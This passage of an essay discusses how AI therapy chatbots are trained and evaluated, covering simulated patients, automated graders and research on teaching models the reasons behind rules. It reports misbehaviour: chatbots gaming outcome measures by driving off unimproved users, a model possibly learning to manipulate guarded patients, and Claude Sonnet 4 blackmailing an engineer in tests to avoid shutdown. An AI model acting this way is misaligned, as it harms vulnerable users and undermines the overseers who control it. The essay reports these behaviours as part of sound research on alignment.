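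A system could also improve the measured outcome without helping anyone. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 100 users improve by 8 points on a depression questionnaire and the rest don't improve, so the average improvement is 4 points. If the chatbot annoys half of the unimproved users into leaving before the final questionnaire, the average among those who remain is 5.3. Counting everyone who started would prevent this, but the developer would have to guess the missing scores. A chatbot might also learn to make users reluctant to report that they feel worse.

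Human therapists use outcomes more modestly. In many trials, clients fill in a short questionnaire at each session, and software warns the therapist if someone isn't recovering as expected. Therapists seem to need the warning, since in a 2005 study by Hannan and colleagues they predicted that 3 of 550 clients would end up worse, but 40 did. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 58 studies, de Jong and colleagues found that giving feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, and by a similar 0.17 among clients who weren't progressing as expected.

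The benefit is small, but feedback is cheap and works with any kind of therapy. A therapist can use it to learn that the current approach isn't working, even if nobody knows why. The therapist still has to decide what to change, which may be one reason the benefit isn't larger.

Developers can avoid the wait by training on simulated patients. One language model plays the patient, another plays the therapist, and a third grades the transcript, so a developer can run thousands of sessions at once. *TherapyGym* expanded 106 patient profiles to 13,093 and rewarded its chatbot for replies that an automated judge rated as skilful and safe.

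Schmidgall and colleagues trained their interviewer in the same general way, starting from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. They generated 48,243 fictional patients, whose moods changed during the interview. The patients held back important facts until the interviewer had built some rapport and asked the right questions. After each interview, a larger model graded the transcript, the diagnosis and the treatment plan.

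To test the training with people, the researchers had 32 psychiatrists play patients in text conversations with the model before and after training. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which version they were reading. They gave the trained model the higher score in 46 of 60 pairs. Its average score for clinical skill rose from 2.32 to 3.04 out of 5, just above "satisfactory". It recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in 46.7% of the interviews, up from 26.7%. In a separate set of simulated emergencies and other difficult cases, it failed to send patients for urgent care when they needed it 12.9% of the time, down from 30.5%.

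So practice on simulated patients can teach skills that carry over to conversations with people. But the simulation greatly exaggerated the improvement. The effect size was 2.11 with simulated patients and an automated grader, and 0.71 when psychiatrists played the patients and did the grading. The cases that improved most in simulation weren't reliably the ones that improved most with people.

The simulated patients may have been too easy to interview. The trained model typically took 16 turns to interview one, compared with 60 when a psychiatrist played the same patient, although the two settings also used different interfaces. *PatientAct* (Sabour, NG and colleagues, 2026) describes current simulated clients as overly cooperative, revealing too much too soon, accepting the therapist's new way of seeing things without resistance and resolving their main problem in one session. A model that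 practises on such clients could learn that a single good reframing cures people. *PatientAct* tries to correct this by working out the client's emotional reaction before each reply and making the client resist questions about sensitive subjects.

Even with more realistic simulated patients, the model would still be trained on ratings rather than outcomes, because a simulated patient has no illness to recover from. In Schmidgall and colleagues' study, the automated grader's scores improved most for alliance and communication, rising from 0.32 to 0.83 out of 1. Psychiatrists who read transcripts of the model's conversations with humans found no significant improvement in how well it fostered a relationship. But the psychiatrists who had played the patients reported better rapport after training, so the model hadn't just learned to score well with the grader. The researchers warn that rewarding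 a model for getting guarded patients to open up could also teach it to manipulate them.

### Reasons

If a system knows what the thought diary is for, it may be able to tell when to drop it. Askell and Carlsmith therefore explain most of what they ask of Claude and keep strict rules to a minimum. They expect a model to learn more from an unexplained rule than its author intended. In their example, a model has to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when this doesn't serve the person. It might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping, and then behave that way elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says that the company's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, and that models need to understand the reasons behind broad principles to apply them in new situations.

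Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested part of this idea in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. To stop this, the researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, misconduct fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the researchers made the training sets the same size.

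The researchers then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but gave thoughtful advice to a user with an ethical dilemma. These worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better on a broader set of safety tests. In preparing the advice, a model compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. When the researchers skipped that step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

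These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. To get the better examples, the researchers told the model to be transparent, oppose deception and respect social norms, and those instructions could have improved the answers in other ways. The rewriting step may also have changed the advice as well as the explanation.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that the reasons given for a set of examples can change what a model learns from them. They trained two copies of a model on different documents explaining its supposed values, then on the same conversations about cheese, in which it preferred, for instance, cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents attributed such preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other to a fondness for America. The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave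 more pro-American answers to political questions.

The researchers also compared explaining the rules with adding more rules. All versions of their specification had the same five core rules. One had only those rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third used about as much text to add detailed sub-rules. Both additions made the models behave better in scenarios where they could do harm to avoid being replaced. Some of the benefit of explaining a rule may therefore come just from saying more about it. But explanations were better at preventing models from twisting a rule to justify something harmful. One model twisted rules this way 20% of the time with the core rules alone, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

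For that model, reading about the specification and then training on examples reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5%, while training only on examples that included written reasoning reduced it to 48%. The gap was much smaller for a newer model, 7% against 14%, and disappeared with enough examples. Reasons may therefore be most valuable when good examples are scarce, as they are in therapy. But these tests all measured misconduct such as blackmail and leaking secrets, where the right answer is fairly clear. It is uncertain how well the results apply to a decision like whether a grieving client should keep a diary.

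A model can also learn to repeat reasons without acting on them. When Google DeepMind tried the method on Gemini 3 Flash, early versions got better at naming the values in the documents before they reliably acted on them in conversation. After many weeks of work, later versions behaved better on most of the safety tests. Kutasov and colleagues looked for the same problem and found that models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better.

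The more serious objection is that the stated reason may be wrong. Therapists have had plenty of convincing explanations that didn't hold up, including two opposite theories of how breathing exercises cure panic. In the cheese experiment, each model extended the reason it had been given to subjects the examples never mentioned, and a model would presumably extend a mistaken reason just as far.

Suppose a developer explains that muscle tension causes panic attacks and that relaxation relieves them. A model trained only on transcripts might teach relaxation to patients like those in the transcripts. A model that had also learned the explanation might tell a patient to relax during interoceptive exposure, which is meant to show the patient that a racing heart is harmless. The explanation would then have led the model to undermine the exposure, which probably works.

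Askell and Carlsmith expect some of their own thinking to look misguided, or even deeply wrong, in retrospect, and they plan to keep revising the document. A therapy developer could go further and state how strong the evidence for each reason is and when the system should give up on a technique. The instructions might say that the diary is meant to help by correcting distorted thoughts, that the evidence for this is weak, and that the system should try something else if the client isn't improving after a few weeks. Stating a reason also gives researchers something to test. Beck's manual explained why work on core schemas should help, so Jacobson and colleagues could test that explanation by leaving the work out.
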